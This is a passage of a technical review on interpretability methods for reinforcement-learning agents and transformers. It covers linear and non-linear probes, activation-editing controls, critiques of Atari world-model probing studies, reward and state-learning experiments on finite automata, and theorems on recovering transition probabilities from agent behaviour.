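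But both training setups made the algorithm easy to find. Liang and Lai trained a single-layer network with no MLP to reproduce the SARSA update itself, and their prompt already separated features, rewards and $w$. Mo and colleagues likewise supervised only the final update, and their network learned to compare actions without direct supervision. However, their attention mask let each transition attend only to its own possible next actions. Both convergence proofs are local, so they apply only when training starts close enough to a solution.

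Llama learned from text, with many softmax heads and MLPs and no examples of TD updates to imitate. The constructions show that a transformer could run TD learning in one pass, but not that Llama does. They suggest a more specific test than a correlation over all states. If each round of TD learning takes place in later layers than the one before, the effect of a reward should spread to earlier states in later layers. After one episode in the corridor, a probe should decode the value of position 3 first, then position 2 in a later layer, then position 1 in a layer after that. A planner that applies the Bellman equation once per layer would show the same order, so telling the two apart would also require checking whether $\hat{P}$ is decodable and whether changing it changes the values.

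Researchers can also avoid this ambiguity by training a model to follow one explicit strategy. In 2023, Chentian Jiang, Nan Rosemary Ke and Hado van Hasselt trained a transformer to read an agent's history and output a partial MDP, a small model that leaves out some of the environment's details. A separate program then runs value iteration on it, applying the Bellman optimality equation repeatedly until the values converge. The transformer outputs its estimates of the transitions $P$ and rewards $R$, so nobody needs a probe to find them. Because the separate program computes the values, the transformer's activations need not contain them.

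## Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Most networks do not output their estimates of $P$ and $R$, so researchers have to probe for them. A probe can succeed even when later layers do not use the quantity it reads, as with the activation for $V$ in the corridor network. Researchers can test whether later layers use it by editing the activations, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes.

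Before such an intervention, we need to predict specifically how the output should change. Suppose a network predicts the corridor agent's next position, and we change the encoded position from 0 to 1 before a step right. If the later layers use this encoding, the network should predict position 2. If it instead spreads its probability across all four positions, the intervention has only damaged the network.

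The size of the effect also needs to be compared with that of other edits, because almost any edit changes the output a little. Suppose an output is $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, and we add $\alpha v$ to $h$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. The output changes by $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$. For a random direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions, $u \cdot v$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 1/16 with 256 activations. An edit along a probe's direction should therefore have a clearly larger effect than random edits of the same length. A stricter control would edit along the difference between two ordinary activation vectors, because activations hardly vary along many random directions, and later layers may ignore those directions.

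Edited activations should stay near their normal range. Adding 40 to the encoded position in a four-position corridor produces a code that no state has, so we learn little from the network's response. Copying part of the activations from another input usually avoids such extreme values, although the old and new parts may still form an unusual combination.

The steering test on the Manhattan network checked a specific prediction of this kind. One of the Sokoban studies compared its edits with random vectors, and the Llama study zeroed unrelated latents as a control. A recent study of Atari games shows what can go wrong without such checks.

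### Ball positions in two Atari simulators

IRIS and DIAMOND are networks that learn to predict a game's next screen image, so that an agent can train in the simulated game. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next image's tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND uses a U-Net, which compresses the image to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and expands it again. Skip connections carry activations from early layers directly to late ones.

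In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, with labels taken from each game's memory. The table gives the R-squared on held-out Breakout frames at each network's best layer.

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
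| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

These targets describe the state of the game, not its transitions or rewards. The score comes closest to a reward, since the reward in Breakout is the increase in the score, but a linear probe can read the score from the raw pixels. The ball's position is more informative, but in IRIS a probe on the image encoder already reaches an R-squared of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer that makes the predictions reaches only 0.85.

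Zhang concludes that both networks encode the state approximately linearly. The main exception is a late layer of DIAMOND, where the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout has an R-squared of −0.27, but the non-linear probe reaches 0.91. Zhang interprets this as non-linear encoding caused by the skip connections.

A strongly negative score is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a quantity has no linear relation to the activations, the best linear probe has an R-squared of 0, as in the example with two bits. A probe scores well below 0 only if it has fitted patterns in its training data that don't hold in the held-out data. Zhang's regressions do this, since they score about −0.5 on shuffled labels, where there is nothing to learn. The formula for ordinary least squares gives the same figure for about 2,700 inputs and 8,000 training frames, the number left after holding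 out a fifth of the data.

Zhang does not state how many inputs the probes had. If DIAMOND receives images of 64 by 64 pixels and the probe reads all 64 channels at full resolution, the probe has 262,144 inputs, far more than the number of frames. At an eighth of the width and height, it has 4,096. This difference could also explain why the linear scores for the ball are highest at the bottleneck and fall on either side of it.

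The number of inputs cannot fully explain the linear probe's negative R-squared in Breakout, because a linear probe on the same layer has an R-squared of 0.95 in Pong. Pong also uses the same architecture, which counts against the skip connections as a sufficient cause. Breakout's many bricks may add variation that a lightly regularised regression fits by accident. The non-linear probe shows that the layer contains the ball's position in Breakout, but we cannot tell in what form. Zhang used a fixed penalty on large weights, and increasing it would be an easy check. A large enough penalty shrinks the weights towards zero and raises the score to about 0, and a well-chosen one might do much better.

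The random-model baseline has a similar problem. Its result for the game's score is −1.18, even though the pixels show that score almost perfectly, so the result probably reflects a poor fit more than missing information.

### Edits to IRIS

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the encoding. In layer 5, the edit was

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $w$ holds the weights of a linear probe. The outcome was the KL divergence between the predicted next tokens before and after the edit. It grew with the size of the edit, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the network uses these linear representations.

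But we should expect a correlation of about this size for almost any direction. The divergence is zero when $\alpha = 0$ and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there. For small edits, it therefore grows roughly as $c\,\alpha^2$, where $c$ depends on the direction. If the edit sizes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{15}}{4} \approx 0.968$$

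whatever the value of $c$. A random direction would give the same correlation as long as the output depends on it at all. What could distinguish the probe's direction is a large $c$, but Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

The effects were also small. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, while replacing the whole token that covers the score and some bricks gave a divergence above 1. Because the paddle's effect was about 16 times larger than the ball's, Zhang suggests that the network relies more on the paddle. However, an edit of size $\alpha$ changes the probe's prediction by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, and $\lVert w \rVert$ differs between probes, so the same $\alpha$ may shift the paddle's predicted position much further than the ball's.

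The divergence would be positive whether the edit moved the ball right, moved it left or blurred the bricks, so it also can't be used to tell these changes apart. IRIS can turn its predicted tokens back into an image, which allows a better test. One could edit the activations so that the probe reads a position ten pixels further right, then check whether the ball in the predicted image moves ten pixels right and the rest of the image stays the same.

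### When reward teaches an agent the state

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used tasks in which an edit has a predicted effect on the agent's action. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it reads symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the last state is accepting.

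Because the automaton is known, one can compute the best possible result exactly. Let $f(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and let $c$ be the probability that the agent is in control. With $r$ steps left,

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(f(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname*{mean}_a V(f(q,a),\,r-1)$$

and $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For example, in the parity task the agent must end with an even number of 1s. If it controls the last step and knows the current parity, it always wins. If the environment controls that step, it wins half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the optimum.

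Allchin trained recurrent networks (GRUs with 128 activations) and used linear probes to predict the task's hidden state. The same kind of network had enough capacity to track the state perfectly when trained on the correct states, but training on reward alone often failed. The table compares PPO with A2C, a simpler method that also adjusts the policy directly. Reward is a fraction of the optimum, and the probe's score is how far its accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common state. In the second task, the symbols spell a binary number that must be divisible by 3.

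| Training method | Parity, reward | Parity, probe | Divisible by 3, reward | Divisible by 3, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

Five times as much training let A2C solve the second task and raised the probe's score to +0.34, but made no difference on parity.

Allchin suggests that the reward often carries too little information about early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes both parities equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on what the agent did before. If the agent ignores later symbols when choosing its actions, an early choice affects the expected reward only when the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, this has probability $0.5^{10}$, about 0.001. An agent that reacts to later symbols can avoid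 the problem, so this does not prove that learning is impossible.

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Every earlier symbol still affects the current state, so the agent cannot forget the past. Allchin trained agents on 153 new random automata and counted a failure when the probe closed less than half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. A non-linear probe also failed on 103 of these 106 automata, so a non-linear encoding probably does not explain most of the failures. Agents rarely earned a high reward without a decodable state, reaching 85 per cent of the optimum in only two of the 106 failures.

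To test whether agents use a decodable state, Allchin moved the activations along the direction for another state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one predicted by the automaton. As a control, Allchin moved the activations the same distance in a random direction.

| Agents | Predicted action after state edit | Predicted action after random edit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven also trained to predict the true state | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |
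| Five trained on reward alone, one task | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |

The second row is for a task in which the symbols must end with 101. The state was easy to decode, but the state edit did better than the random edit in only three of the five agents. Agents with the same architecture and task can therefore differ in whether they use a state that a linear probe can read.

The strongest results come from agents that received the true state as a training signal, so they do not show that reward alone usually produces an encoding that agents use. Edits of matched length may still produce unrealistic activations. The later layers may use the state even when few edits succeed, because the probe's weights may differ from the direction those layers read.

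In a preliminary experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, Allchin also found that a linear probe could decode state information from a model that played badly. After one training run collapsed, the model earned 6 per cent of the best possible reward, less than random play, but the probe still identified one of seven states with a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent.

### Edits to non-linear encodings

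To edit a linear encoding, one adds a multiple of a direction. A non-linear encoding requires a map from the desired quantity back to a realistic activation vector. Researchers can use an invertible map $\phi$ that turns the activations $h$ into new coordinates, one or more of which represent the quantity. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input and map the result back:

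$$z = \phi(h), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(z')$$

This method belongs to causal abstraction, which tests whether an algorithm with named intermediate variables describes a network. The test compares the network's output after the swap with the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to its variable. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most such studies restrict $\phi$ to linear maps.

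Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses, because under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network. The network must solve the task, the possible inputs must be countable, and each layer must give different inputs different activations. For every possible output, each layer must have an activation vector that produces it. The network must also have enough suitably ordered neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

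Roughly, if the activations identify the input, $\phi$ can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can look up an activation vector that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, even if the network computes its answers in a completely different way.

The assumptions are plausible for many but not all networks. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always keep different inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. But some outputs may be unreachable when the output layer is too narrow. A map that exists in theory may also be impossible to learn from limited data.

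In experiments, however, learned maps came close to the theoretical result. One test used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must predict who receives it. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps were 100 per cent accurate on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-weight model, the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

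Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify taking this as evidence for linear encodings. Linear maps may be too weak to make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it lacks. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps would then miss a non-linear encoding that the network uses, while more flexible maps could find one that it does not use.

Testing on held-out data partly guards against a non-linear map that stores the answers itself. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map no longer worked. In an MDP, researchers can learn the map on some states and test it by editing the activations of others. They can also try the same kind of map on an untrained network, and keep the map too simple to store many answers. Csordás and colleagues used a map this simple when they edited GRUs by scale.

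No one seems to have published a direct reply to the theorem. A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (2026), shows that restricting the map to linear functions does not fully remove the problem, because even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Parasite Features* still recommends flexible maps when simple methods fail, and notes that a spurious pathway does not rule out a real encoding elsewhere in the network.

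### Recovering transitions from behaviour

For transition probabilities, one can avoid choosing a map by studying the agent's behaviour instead of its activations. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximation of $P$. The agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as reaching certain states in a given order, and the goal's depth is the number of steps. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

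The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random. A later version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), gives the error of the recovered probabilities as at most

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

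If the true probability is 0.75 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.065 for $n = 101$ and 0.020 for $n = 1{,}001$.

The proof recovers each probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The agent must return to $s$ and take $a$ there $N$ times. It can bet that at most $k$ of these attempts will lead to $s'$, or that more than $k$ will. Its first action indicates its bet, with one specified action for "at most" and another for "more than".

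With $N = 10$ and a true probability of 0.75, the chance of more than seven successes is 0.53, and the chance of more than eight is 0.24. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than" up to $k = 7$ and switches at $k = 8$. For small $\delta$, the proof's estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by $N$, which gives $(8 - 0.5)/10 = 0.75$. The exact match is luck, since ten attempts cannot distinguish 0.75 from nearby probabilities. An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ might switch at $k = 7, because the two bets are almost equally good there, and the estimate would be 0.65.

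The bets require planning over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. Such an agent's choices show which action is most likely to reach a set of states, but not how likely that action is to reach it. For instance, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever those effects were.

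They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem does not cover partly observed environments or random policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses such cases, according to its title.

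The theorem does not show whether a network encodes transition probabilities linearly, because it depends only on the network's outputs. Suppose an activation equals $p$, the probability that a step succeeds. If we replace it with $p^3$ and have the next layer take the cube root, the agent behaves exactly as before. We can still infer the same probability from its bets, but the activation is no longer linear in $p$. The network may also store the probabilities in its weights, or spread them over its responses to different goals. The theorem would also apply to a huge table that lists the right action for every goal, although no single entry contains a probability.

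Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent plans with it. They also warn that interventions risk circular reasoning. Assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to an edited world state comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world. This is a problem for studies that take such responses for granted, but less so for an experiment in which the predicted response may fail to occur, as it did in two of Allchin's five agents.

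Researchers could combine the two approaches in environments where $p$ varies from one episode to the next. They could use the bets to recover the agent's estimate of $p$ in each episode and train a linear probe to predict that estimate from the activations. They could then edit the activations along the probe's direction and offer the bets again. If the recovered probability changed by the predicted amount, and edits of the same length in random directions had little effect, that would be good evidence that the agent uses a linear encoding of $p$.
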